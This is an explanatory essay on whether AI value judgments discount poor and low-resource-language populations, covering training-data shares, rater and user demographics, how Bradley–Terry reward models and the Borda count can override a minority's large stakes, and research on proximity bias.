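# Whether AI value judgments discount people who are underrepresented in training and interaction data

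## What it means for a model to discount a group of people

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large body of human writing. People use these models to write letters, fix software and help make decisions about other people, such as which applicant to interview, how urgent a patient's symptoms are, or which district should receive aid. Hardly any of the writing that models learn from comes from speakers of low-resource languages (languages with little digital text, however many people speak them) or from people at or near the international extreme-poverty line, many of whom are offline. In 2024 the World Bank put 8.5 per cent of humanity below the line then in use, $2.15 a day, as quoted in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026), a study of Sri Lanka.

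A model discounts a group when it gives that group's interests less weight than another group's equal interests. A model that recommends giving a grant to the people who would gain most from it therefore discounts nobody, even if the people who miss out are poor.

A value judgment here is any output that ranks, prices, allocates or advises in a way that affects people's interests. This includes explicit moral verdicts as well as a list of villages in order of need, a suggested salary, or advice to see a doctor next week rather than tonight.

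### How models learn, and how researchers test them

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word in text, and a procedure adjusts its internal numbers after each error. The model learns grammar, facts, and any associations the text contains about places and peoples. In feedback training, people (or programs standing in for them) rate or compare the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred answers. Interaction data means these ratings and comparisons, plus any user conversations used in training.

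The second stage, feedback training, can reduce biases that a model picked up from text. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study of OpenAI's own models, gives the example of a user who types only "44:4". Before feedback training, one model told a user named Melissa that this was a ratio of adults to infants, and told a user named Anthony that it had to do with chromosomes and genetic algorithms. After feedback training, it told both users that 44 divided by 4 is 11. One pair of answers proves little, because answers vary from run to run, but across four models and a range of tasks, gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after this stage. Feedback training can also introduce the preferences of whoever gives the feedback.

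Researchers audit for such biases by changing one feature of a person or place in the input and recording how the output changes. In a 2004 study, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan used this method on employers, sending out thousands of fictitious job applications. Those with names like Emily or Greg drew 50 per cent more callbacks than those with names like Lakisha or Jamal. Eloundou and colleagues similarly tested chatbots by replaying users' first messages under different names.

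An audit can show that the output depends on the feature, but it is harder to show why. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) describes an audit in which models chose between requesters from the Global North and the Global South and justified the choice. Justifications for Southern requesters emphasized need and limited access, while those for Northern requesters emphasized reputation and expertise. If a model chose the Northern requester, it might have given less weight to the Southern requester's interests, or it might only have expected the Southern requester to do less with the help.

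### A score, and four ways to lower it

It helps to write the judgment as a score for each group:

score = moral weight × number of people × estimated benefit per person

Moral weight is how much a unit of benefit or harm to a person counts. The number of people is how many the model takes into account, which may be fewer than exist. A model that answers in prose need not calculate the formula, but its answer can still get any of the terms wrong.

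Impartiality means counting equal interests equally, whoever and wherever the person is, but it allows extra weight for people who are badly off. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked 2,068 adults in the United Kingdom how valuable it is to raise a person's life satisfaction by one point on a scale from 0 to 10. With the step from 2 to 3 set at 100, the median respondent valued the step from 9 to 10 at 49. They summarise the answers with a weight of U^(−α), where U is a person's current life satisfaction and α is about 0.48. An α of zero would give Bentham's sum of everyone's wellbeing, and as α grows without limit only the least happy person matters, which is Rawls's position. Whatever the value of α, Layard and Oparina require that total welfare stay the same if two people trade places on the scale, so a person's weight can depend on their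 life satisfaction but not on who they are.

Suppose an aid agency can pay for only one of two grants and asks a model which to choose. The first would raise wellbeing by 10 units in each of 100 herding households that few surveys have covered. The second would raise it by 6 units in each of 100 households in a well-documented town. With equal weights and correct estimates, the herders score 1,000 and the town scores 600. The herders can lose in four ways.

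| Route | What happens | Herders | Town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower moral weight | A herder's unit counts half | 0.5 × 100 × 10 = 500 | 600 |
| Wrong estimate | The model puts the herders' benefit at 5.2 | 100 × 5.2 = 520 | 600 |
| Omission | The herders never enter the comparison | 0 | 600 |
| Money as the measure | A unit is worth $2 to a herder and $5 in town | 100 × 10 × $2 = $2,000 | 100 × 6 × $5 = $3,000 |

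A model can discount a group by omitting only some of its members. If it overlooks 41 of the herding households, the other 59 bring in 590 and the town still wins. *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (2023) found that ten language models underpredicted some countries, and that the probability of a country's name closely followed how often the training text mentioned it. People can also be missing from the data before any model uses it. Algama and colleagues, whose Sri Lankan study estimates poverty from phone records and satellite images, warn that people without phones may be poorly represented, and that adding up their neighbours' calls does not correct this.

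Every answer leaves something out, and some omissions are harmless. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines erasure as the de-emphasis of somebody or something in an output, compared with an alternative output that would do less to repeat an unjust pattern. Whether an omission counts as erasure also depends on what knowledge the output ought to reflect. A list without the herders would erase nobody if the agency had asked only about towns, but it might well erase them if the agency had asked about the whole country. If the facts about the herders exist only in a language the model handles badly, that would be a poor excuse for leaving them out. Liu and colleagues note that users of a general-purpose system may reasonably expect it to draw on such knowledge.

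Measuring value in money can produce a discount without any lower regard for the poor or any factual error. *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* (2024) treats willingness to pay as a function of how much a buyer wants something and the buyer's income, and the planner in its model sees only the resulting amount. In the table, a herding household would pay $20 for its 10 units and a town household $30 for its 6. The herders want the grant more but would pay less for it, so measuring by price gives each of their units 0.4 times the weight of a town household's. Layard and Oparina also object that incomes and willingness to pay cannot reflect how being sick or sacked affects a person.

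### Estimates from thin data

The figure of 5.2 comes from a standard piece of statistics. A prior is what one would guess about a case before seeing any evidence on it. The charity evaluator GiveWell set out the rule in a blog post, *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011): when the prior and the error in the evidence both follow a bell curve, the best estimate is an average of the two, each weighted by its precision. A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars should therefore rank below one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. *Degrees of Devaluation* (2026), which applies the rule to employers judging graduates in India, writes the weight on the prior as

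λ = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

where σ² measures the noise in the evidence about the individual and τ² the spread of true values around the prior. Say the prior for a grant of this kind is 4 units, and the noise in the evidence on the herders is four times the spread. Then λ is 0.8, and the estimate is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2. The town has good surveys, so λ is close to zero there and its estimate stays near 6.

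This pull towards the average is often sensible, because small samples vary widely. Holsbø and Perduca (2018), in *Shrinkage estimation of rate statistics*, recall that this is why small schools crowd both the top and the bottom of league tables. Their method moves each town's crime rate towards the national average, further for smaller towns, and in simulations it lowers the total error. But the pull distorts estimates for cases that really are unusual. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, describe a model trained on one place with a wealth index of 80 and thousands with an index near 70. When the next place looks like an 80, the model's safest guess is closer to 70. On African survey data, their predictions made poor places look richer than they are and rich places poorer. This also shrinks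 the estimated effect of an aid programme. If predictions move only k points for each point of true wealth, with k below 1, a programme that raises wealth by 10 points appears to raise it by 10k.

Thin data can also help a group. If the true benefit to the herders had been 2 units, the same rule would have given 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.6, which overstates the benefit. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of economic models, makes the general point that two groups with the same prior receive the same payment on average if payment is proportional to the estimate, however noisy the data on one of them. This no longer holds if rewards rise faster than the estimate. A cut-off can also help or hurt a group. A funder who backs only grants with an estimate above 6 will rarely choose from a group whose estimates all cluster around 4, while a funder with a cut-off of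 3 will approve nearly all of them.

Aid allocated using satellite-based poverty maps can shortchange either rural or urban areas. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) simulated aid programmes for the poorest fifth of regions in ten countries. In eight of them, the maps gave rural areas 1 to 5 percentage points less of the aid than survey data would have, seemingly in large part because the models overestimated the wealth of poor rural places, predicting values too close to the mean. In the Philippines and the United States, rural areas got 2 to 3 points more, apparently because the models associated built-up land with wealth and missed the urban poor.

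Language models make similar errors. They estimate public opinion less accurately in countries with low incomes and little internet access, according to *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026). This is an accuracy gap, a difference in how correctly a model answers or describes one group compared with another. It measures the size of the errors but not their direction. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) examined direction by having four models, all since superseded, predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries. After allowing for personal circumstances, countries differed from the United States by −2.1 to +1.0 points, but the models mostly predicted differences within half a point of zero. They put Ethiopia and Zimbabwe too high and Mexico and Colombia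 too low. If low satisfaction were treated as a sign of need, Ethiopians would get too little help and Mexicans too much. Another error in the study more consistently disadvantages less developed countries. Extra income goes with a larger rise in satisfaction there, but the models predicted almost the same rise everywhere, which understates what a cash grant does for the poor.

### One choice, several remedies

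The agency in the example sees that the model picked the town, but not why. Economists face the same difficulty with human discrimination, which they usually trace either to dislike of a group or to beliefs about it. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, show that false beliefs can be mistaken for dislike, and that fewer than 7 per cent of the economics papers they reviewed had considered false beliefs. One way to check a model is to state the benefit, 10 units, in the prompt. A model that had only misestimated the benefit should then switch to the herders, whereas one that gives them half weight should still pick the town.

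The remedy for a wrong estimate is therefore better information, which can work better than changing the decision rule. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) compares these two approaches for a lender with poor data on a disadvantaged group. Affirmative action gets loans to more of that group's creditworthy applicants but to fewer of the other group's. Better data also helps the disadvantaged group, and it leaves the other group's outcomes about the same. Better information may only partly correct a language model's estimates. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Haiku that life satisfaction in sub-Saharan countries is typically low, its errors for those countries shrank but did not disappear, and its predictions for Latin America also changed.

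Facts about the herders don't help if the herders were left off the list. To address omission, *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) advises policymakers to identify whom a model is likely to under-represent and to bring in information from outside the model. If the discount comes from measuring value in money, a different unit is needed. Telling a model to disregard who people are, the obvious remedy when it gives some of them low moral weight, can backfire. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which probability theory determines how much a model should trust a report. Models disregarded useful reports when the description of the reporter mentioned certain identities, and telling them to ignore the description made this worse.

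The routes can also have opposite effects. If a model gives the herders a weight of 1.1 because they are poor, but still puts their benefit at 5.2, they score 572 and lose. A model could therefore favour the poor when asked directly and still pass them over in practice.

### Who bears the harm

Unlike the example, much of the research does not concern allocation. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes allocational harms, where a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, from representational harms, where it demeans a group, shows it in a worse light or fails to recognise that it exists. Of the 146 papers on bias surveyed, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive and four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues hold that misdescribing a group is a harm in its own right. It may also lower the group's score later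 by affecting the estimated benefit, but that link needs its own evidence.

The person who asks may also be different from the person being judged. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness to the user first-person fairness and fairness to the people whom a system ranks third-person fairness. Users can lose out directly. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that cues to identity in a question changed the medical advice and the salary that models recommended. Models can also affect people who never use them, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of patients whose doctor takes notes with a model's help. People without internet access are nearly always in the patients' position and cannot correct or rate the model's answer.

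## Who is missing from the data, and how training turns absence into weight

Training draws on different people at each stage. Developers take most pretraining text from the web, then pay raters to compare a model's answers, and some train on users' conversations. The very poor are scarce in all three sources. Their scarcity in the text mostly affects what a model knows and whom it mentions, while their scarcity in the ratings can affect how much weight the model gives their interests.

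### Web text

English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026). Languages of low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

The shortage is most extreme in Africa, which has over 2,000 of the world's 7,000 or so languages. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) counted documents in FineWeb2, a public collection of non-English web pages that developers often use for training. Of more than 4 billion documents, 605 million are in Russian and 332 million in French. All African languages together make up less than 0.5 per cent, so Russian has more than 25 times as many documents as all of them combined. Including English pages would make the African share even smaller.

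Wikipedia is also uneven. Of its 341 active language editions, 53 are African, but together they hold less than 5 per cent of its more than 65 million articles. German alone has 4.6 per cent. African languages also differ widely in how much text they have. Egyptian Arabic has the most on Wikipedia and Moroccan Arabic has the most in FineWeb2, with Afrikaans second in both. Swahili, the most widely spoken indigenous African language, is third in one and fourth in the other.

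These figures count languages rather than people, so they understate how much of the web Africans write. A Senegalese journalist who writes in French, for example, adds to the French total. But the people missed this way are mainly those with enough schooling to write in a second language. A farmer who speaks only Wolof is about as absent from the web as the figures suggest. Azime and colleagues also warn that their results depend heavily on the software that identifies each page's language.

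How does a small share of the text affect the model? If several groups write about the same subject, the best prediction of the next word is a blend of what they would write:

P(word | context) = s₁P₁(word | context) + s₂P₂(word | context) + …

Here s₁ is group 1's share of the text in that context, and P₁ is the probability that a writer from group 1 would use the word. Suppose outsiders wrote 98 of every 100 passages about herders' lives, and herders wrote the other two. In 98 of 100 cases, a model that had learned this text perfectly would continue a sentence about herders' lives as an outsider would.

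A group's influence on an answer depends on its share of the training text for that context, not its share of the whole web. When someone asks a question in Wolof, text by Wolof speakers has most of the influence, though there may be too little of it for a model to learn from. When an official asks in English about Wolof-speaking farmers, the answer rests mostly on what other people have written about them in English. Developers can raise a small language's share by repeating its text during training, but the repeats contain no new facts.

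None of this assigns moral weight, because a model that predicts text does not add up anyone's interests. A group that writes nothing could still receive full weight if the people who write about it give it full weight. Missing data more directly affects the other terms of the score, because a model trained on little text about a group may misjudge how much the group would benefit or leave the group out.

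### People who appear only in other people's writing

Web collection leaves out communities with little or no internet access. Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025), in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way*, cite a 2023 paper that puts these communities at 37 per cent of the world's population. Some other communities have internet access but struggle to produce any written text, and much of what they know never takes digital form.

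Many of these people appear in text as subjects rather than authors. Most writing about the very poor comes from aid agencies, officials, researchers and journalists. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a typical case in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026). In Burkina Faso, a team with the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards, which showed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. They also showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present.

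The women in those registers benefit if the clinics plan better, without having to go online. But the data about them is only what clinic staff wrote down. The gap between the two numbers might mean that women gave birth at home, that they went elsewhere, or that someone didn't fill in a form. The team is investigating. The women could explain much of the gap, and so could women who never came to the clinic and are not in the registers.

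Outsiders also have their own reasons for writing. An aid agency describes needs to decide whom to help and to justify the expense. Officials record whatever their programme counts. Journalists cover some disasters far more than others. A model trained on such text could learn much more about what poor people lack than about what they want or are good at. That would fit the audit in which models cited need when the requester was Southern and reputation when the requester was Northern.

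Mihalcea and colleagues describe the problem as one of perspective and illustrate it with an invented case. An 11-year-old boy in Romania asks an AI system for male role models, and it suggests Nicolae Ceaușescu, the former dictator, because of his significant role in the country's history. Ceaușescu did have a significant role, but a Romanian would not have concluded from this that he was a role model.

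Writing by outsiders need not lead to a discount, however. Outsiders also run household surveys, which reach people who have never used the internet. Aid agencies argue for helping the poor, often strongly, and a model trained on many such arguments may well favour poor countries when someone asks it to choose. The same text could therefore raise the moral weight a model gives a group and distort its estimate of what would help that group.

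### Paid raters

Raters are a much smaller group than writers, and researchers know less about them. Mihalcea and colleagues cite a 2018 survey of Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people are paid for small tasks such as labelling data. Three quarters of the workers were in the United States, 16 per cent were in India, and 9 per cent were in all other countries combined. Mihalcea and colleagues report similar proportions in many AI datasets.

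The survey is old, and the raters a particular developer hires may be quite different. Some poorer countries may even supply more than their share of raters, because rating pays better there relative to other jobs. But the work requires a device, an internet connection, a way to receive payment and usually good English. A rater in India is therefore unlikely to be representative of Indian farm labourers, and counting raters by country will tend to make the data look more representative of the poor than it is.

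### Users

AI use is spreading in both rich and poor countries. Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use generative AI in the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) and the Global South. Its figures for 2025 come from *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and its figures for early 2026 come from *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported the latest figures in *微软报告* ("Microsoft report").

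| Period | North | South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The divide is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but the ratio between North and South has hardly changed because use grew by roughly a quarter in both regions. The ratio matters more for training data because it determines each region's share of users. The world average was 18.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Together with the two regional averages, this implies that about a fifth of working-age people live in the North and about two thirds of AI users live in the South.

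The people missing from the user base are mostly those in the poorest countries of the Global South and the poorest people in its other countries, not the Global South as a whole. An earlier edition of Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimated that nearly four billion people lacked the basics for using AI (electricity, an internet connection and a computing device). In some of the least developed countries of sub-Saharan Africa and Asia, fewer than 10 per cent of working-age people used AI. Use was lower in countries where low-resource languages dominate, such as Malawi and Laos, even after Microsoft adjusted for income and internet access.

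That last finding suggests a loop in which models work less well in languages with little text, so fewer speakers use them, and developers then get little feedback in those languages. Better performance can also lead to more use and more feedback. Microsoft attributes part of the rapid growth in AI use in Asia in early 2026 to models' improved command of Asian languages. Some fairly poor countries, including Laos, Cambodia, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan and Vietnam, made strong gains that quarter, according to CoinGeek's *Global AI adoption climbs 1.5% in Q1 2026*.

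Data on a single product shows larger differences. Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so 1 means average use per person. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* put Singapore at 4.6, India at 0.27 and Nigeria at 0.2. India had more conversations than any country except the United States, but only about a quarter of the use expected from its population. In data from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) found no sign that low-use countries were catching up or that high-use countries were pulling away. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the top 20 countries' share of per-person use had risen from 45 to 48 per cent by February 2026.

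AI users in poor countries are also unrepresentative of the people who live there. Anthropic found that early adopters in less developed countries tend to be technical workers with specific, valuable tasks, or students doing coursework, so doubling the number of Nigerian users would bring in more programmers and undergraduates but perhaps very few subsistence farmers.

Even deliberate attempts to hear from everybody leave some people out. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* used an AI interviewer to question people in 159 countries and 70 languages, a much wider range than most surveys reach. One participant was a Nigerian entrepreneur who described living "hand to mouth" with no savings. But all the participants already used Claude, so the study could not include anybody offline.

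Who uses a model is only a rough guide to who shapes it, because developers don't train on every conversation, and outsiders can't easily check which ones they choose to train on. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a handful of laboratories hold most of the data on real conversations, and that the public datasets lean towards casual use.

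### Fitting one reward model to many people

Developers usually turn comparisons into training in two steps. They first fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, to the raters' choices. They then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. The standard formula for the first step is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

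P(A over B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

where u(A) and u(B) are how much the rater values the two answers. Only the difference matters. If it is zero, the rater picks A half the time. If A is better by 1 unit, the rater picks it 73.1 per cent of the time, and if A is better by 30 units, practically always.

The formula describes one set of values, but the comparisons come from many people. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but isn't in the data. Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and would rather read about other things. The chatbot therefore learns to leave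 the grant out, which slightly improves the service for most students but may leave some poor students unaware that they can afford college.

Numbers make the mechanism clearer. Let answer A omit the grant and answer B include it. Of the raters, 95 per cent are better off with A by 1 unit, and 5 per cent are better off with B by 30 units. If these units are comparable between people, the average advantage of A is

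0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 30 = 0.95 − 1.5 = −0.55

so B is better on average. But the majority picks A 73.1 per cent of the time and the minority practically never does. In the pooled data, A therefore wins 0.95 × 73.1 = 69.5 per cent of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry scores that fit this best put A ahead by ln(0.695 / 0.305), or 0.82. The language model then learns to omit the grant.

The table shows what happens when each minority member has more or less to gain from B.

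| Minority's gain from B | Average advantage of A | Comparisons that A wins | Fitted advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 70.8% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 69.7% | 0.83 |
| 30 | −0.55 | 69.5% | 0.82 |
| 300 | −14.05 | 69.5% | 0.82 |
| 30, but no minority raters | −0.55 | 73.1% | 1.00 |

Once a minority rater nearly always picks B, a larger gain no longer changes the data. Raising the gain from 30 units to 300 makes no difference to the reward model, though it matters enormously to the people concerned. In the last row, the group makes up 5 per cent of those affected but none of the raters, so the fitted advantage is the majority's preference, however much the group would gain.

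Recruiting a few more raters from the group would not fix this. With these stakes, B is better on average when the group makes up more than 3.2 per cent (1 in 31) of the population, but the reward model prefers B only when the group supplies more than 31.6 per cent of the raters. If the group's share of the population is between those figures, the model prefers the worse option even when the raters are perfectly representative.

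This is a discount in the strict sense, since equal stakes count for less when they belong to the minority. It can happen without anyone thinking less of the poor, and any small group with a lot at stake would fare the same. But poor people are likely to be in that position often if an answer that saves a rich user a minute can cost a poor user a month's income.

### The Borda count

With more than two answers, the outcome is harder to predict. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted this way ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it.

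Fitting a Bradley–Terry model ends when no change in any answer's score would improve the match with the data, which happens when each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An answer's predicted wins rise with its score, so whichever answer won more comparisons gets the higher score. A small penalty that keeps the scores finite changes them slightly but not their order. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair of answers equally often and that there is unlimited data.

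A second result in the paper explains why the Borda count doesn't reflect large stakes. Each rater's contribution to an answer's count is the answer's percentile in that rater's own ranking. This caps the rater's influence, because an answer they prefer to all others gets the same top percentile whether it is better by a little or by a life-changing amount.

Rankings can still convey something about stakes, and this sometimes helps a minority. Suppose that raters choose without error and that 95 per cent of them rank A first, B second and 19 other answers below. The other 5 per cent rank B first and A last. In each pairwise comparison, an answer earns points equal to the share of raters who prefer it. A earns 0.95 points against each of the 20 other answers, or 19 in total. B earns 0.05 points against A and one point against each of the others, or 19.05 in total. B wins, although 95 per cent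 of raters prefer A to B, because the minority's decision to rank A last also lowers A's score against the 19 other answers.

The same feature can hurt a majority with more at stake. Suppose 100 raters compare three answers. For 55 of them, A is worth 10, B is worth 1 and C is worth nothing. For the other 45, A is worth nothing, B is worth 2 and C is worth 1. A has the highest average value, 5.5 against 1.45 for B and 0.45 for C, and most raters prefer it to each of the others. But A wins only 55 per cent of its comparisons, whereas B wins 45 per cent against A and all of them against C, so the reward model scores B highest. The result therefore depends partly on which other answers the developer included, another decision in which absent groups have no part.

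Pooling does not always go wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model ranks answers by their average value if people's values differ from that average by random amounts that follow the same pattern for every answer. The ranking can go wrong when some answers matter much more than others to a particular group. That is probably less of a risk for questions about the weather than for questions about debt, food prices or whether to pay for a doctor.

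A ceiling also has advantages. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Without a ceiling, a small faction that cared intensely about suppressing a religion would outvote a large, mildly tolerant majority. People would also have a reason to exaggerate if developers asked them how much was at stake for them. Raters can manipulate the Borda count too, by ranking their favourite's strongest rival last. The ceiling is a crude safeguard because it limits the weight of a hungry person's preferences as much as a fanatic's.

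### Repairs, and what they need

The most direct fix would be to collect better information about how much each answer matters to raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, when raters choose without error, no method can always recover the average value of each answer from comparisons alone. A rater who prefers B by 2 units and one who prefers it by 30 give the same reply. If raters instead state how much each answer is worth to them, ordinary regression recovers the average, provided the scale is long enough. On a five-point scale, the 5% minority can put B at most 4 points above A. If the 95% majority puts A ahead by 1 point, the average still favours A by 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75.

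Another approach is to count poor raters' comparisons more heavily, if the developer knows which raters are poor. With half the weight on each group, A's share in the Pell Grant example falls from 69.5 to 36.6 per cent, and the reward model correctly scores B higher. But equal weights can overshoot. If the minority gained only 2 units from B, A would be better on average by 0.85 units, and the weighted model would still score B higher. The right weights depend on how much each group stands to gain or lose, which the comparisons don't measure.

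In a third approach, called max-min, the developer fits a reward model for each group and chooses the answer whose worst-off group does best. This resembles Rawls's position, and it protects a group with a lot to lose, however small the group is. But Bradley–Terry scores, which are fitted to comparison data, show only differences between answers, so somebody has to decide what counts as zero for each group before anyone can say which is worst off. Also, if a group always picks B, the data sets no upper limit on how much it prefers B, and the fitted gap between B's score and the alternative's depends mainly on the penalty that keeps scores finite.

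Unlike the last two methods, Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning does not require knowing who belongs to which group. It predicts a range of values for each answer instead of a single score, so a wide range is a sign that people disagree. A cautious developer can judge each answer by the bottom of its range. In the Pell Grant case, an answer that omitted the grant would have a wide range with a very low bottom, so the system would avoid it.

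They tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They mixed the two sets of judgments without labelling which was which. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in value when all raters judged helpfulness and 77 per cent when all judged harmlessness, but only 53 per cent in the mixture, which showed that the method had detected the disagreement. The researchers also measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture did so 25.1 per cent of the time. The best distributional version, judged by the bottom 1 per cent of its range, did so 13.4 per cent of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent.

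That is encouraging, but the disagreement was between two sets of instructions of similar size, not between a large rich group and a small poor one. Judging by the bottom 1 per cent might also miss a group that supplied less than 1 per cent of the comparisons.

All these repairs require some data from the group. Weighting a group's comparisons more heavily has no effect if there are none. Max-min can protect only groups that have a reward model, and people who never rated anything cannot widen the range of predicted values. A developer could ask other people, or another model, to answer for the group, but the result would be only as good as their predictions of what the group wants.

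Raters do not always judge for themselves alone, however. When a question concerns who should receive aid, a rater in Ohio may prefer the answer that helps people in Burkina Faso. The same can happen in the earlier case where the 5 per cent are not among the raters, if the raters know the stakes and judge on everyone's behalf. Of every 100 people affected, 95 gain 1 unit each from A and five gain 30 units each from B, for totals of 95 and 150. Raters who count everyone equally will tend to choose B. So will raters who give the absent group's gains two thirds of the weight they give their own group's, since B's weighted total is still 100. At half the weight, B's total falls to 75, and raters will tend to choose A. A group with no raters of its own therefore depends on how much other people care about those who are far away.

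## How people favour those near to them, and whether models copy it

Models learn mostly from people who live far from the very poor, so it matters how people treat those at a distance. Proximity bias is the human tendency to care or do more for those who are physically, socially or culturally near. It includes preferring a friend to a stranger, and preferring a stranger in the next town to a stranger on another continent. When an aid agency asks a model where to send help, nearly everyone in the comparison is a stranger to the people who wrote the training text and rated the answers, so it is the second preference that could lead the model to discount the very poor. Most experiments, on people and on models, have measured the preference for friends over strangers.

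### Friends before strangers

Jones and Rachlin (2006), in *Social Discounting*, asked about 300 students to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, from the dearest at number 1 to a mere acquaintance at number 100. For several places on the list, the students chose between a larger sum for themselves alone and $75 each for themselves and the person at that place. By varying the larger sum, Jones and Rachlin found how much a student would give up so that the other person got $75. The typical answers closely followed a curve:

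v = V / (1 + kN)

Here v is the amount given up, N is the person's place on the list, V is the amount for someone at no distance, and k sets how steeply the curve falls. With V at $75 and k at 0.05, near the typical value in the study, a student would give up 75 / 1.5 = $50 for the tenth person, 75 / 2 = $37.50 (half of V) for the twentieth, and 75 / 6 = $12.50 for the hundredth.

N ranks people by social closeness, not physical distance, so a sister overseas may be number 2 while the man next door is number 90. Some of the generosity near the top of the list may also reflect hopes of a favour in return. Because the list stops at acquaintances, the curve doesn't show how a student in New York would weigh a stranger in Ohio against a stranger in Burkina Faso.

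Research on the moral circle includes concern for strangers. The moral circle is the boundary around everyone and everything that a person thinks deserves moral concern. In 2019, Waytz and colleagues published heatmaps showing how American liberals and conservatives spread their concern, from immediate family out to all things in existence. The heatmaps became a meme, and right-wing commentators used them to claim that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their own families.

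Law, Syropoulos and colleagues found otherwise, as Dolan (2026) reported in *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong*. Liberals and conservatives alike put family and friends at the top. The earlier task was based on the assumption that concern spreads outwards step by step, but Law and colleagues let people rate each target separately, from 0 (outside the moral boundary) to 3 (in the inner circle). They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans, a further 3,201 people in four online samples, and 899 in a preregistered replication. Liberals extended more concern to distant targets, but this did not come with less concern for close ones. In the national sample, people who rated outsiders highly also tended to rate their relatives highly. Very conservative participants in that sample showed no clear gap between relatives and outsiders, because they rated relatives a little lower,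 but this did not recur in the replication.

In the replication, participants also divided 100 points of moral concern among the same kinds of target, so giving more to one group left less for the others. With this limit, trade-offs appeared. Liberals gave more points than conservatives to plants and future generations and slightly fewer to family and friends, though family and friends still came first across the political spectrum. Political differences in concern for distant targets were small, often accounting for 1 to 3 per cent of the variance.

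A test can show how much weight a model gives different people only if the model has to allocate something scarce among them, like the 100 points. A person can rate everybody 3 without giving anything up, just as a model can write that all lives matter equally.

### Near strangers and far strangers

Physical distance itself may not make people feel less obliged to help a stranger. Someone who comes across an injured hiker can see the injury, probably shares a country and a language with the hiker, and can be fairly sure that help will work. Someone who reads about an injured herder abroad usually has none of these advantages. Nagel and Waldmann (2013), in *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*, ran five experiments to separate distance from how directly people learn of the need, whether they share a group with the victim, and how effective their help would be. Once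 they had removed these differences, distance had no effect on how obliged people felt. Their Bayesian tests, which can show support for an absence of effect, also favoured this conclusion.

Other studies have found that adults feel less obliged or less willing to help people far away. *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), a review of how moral concern develops, cites three. In one, the effect did not appear when the victim was an identified individual. In another, Levine and Thompson (2004) studied British students' willingness to help after disasters in Europe and South America. The students' willingness depended on whether the researchers had prompted them to think of themselves as European, so Levine and Thompson attributed the effect to shared identity rather than physical distance.

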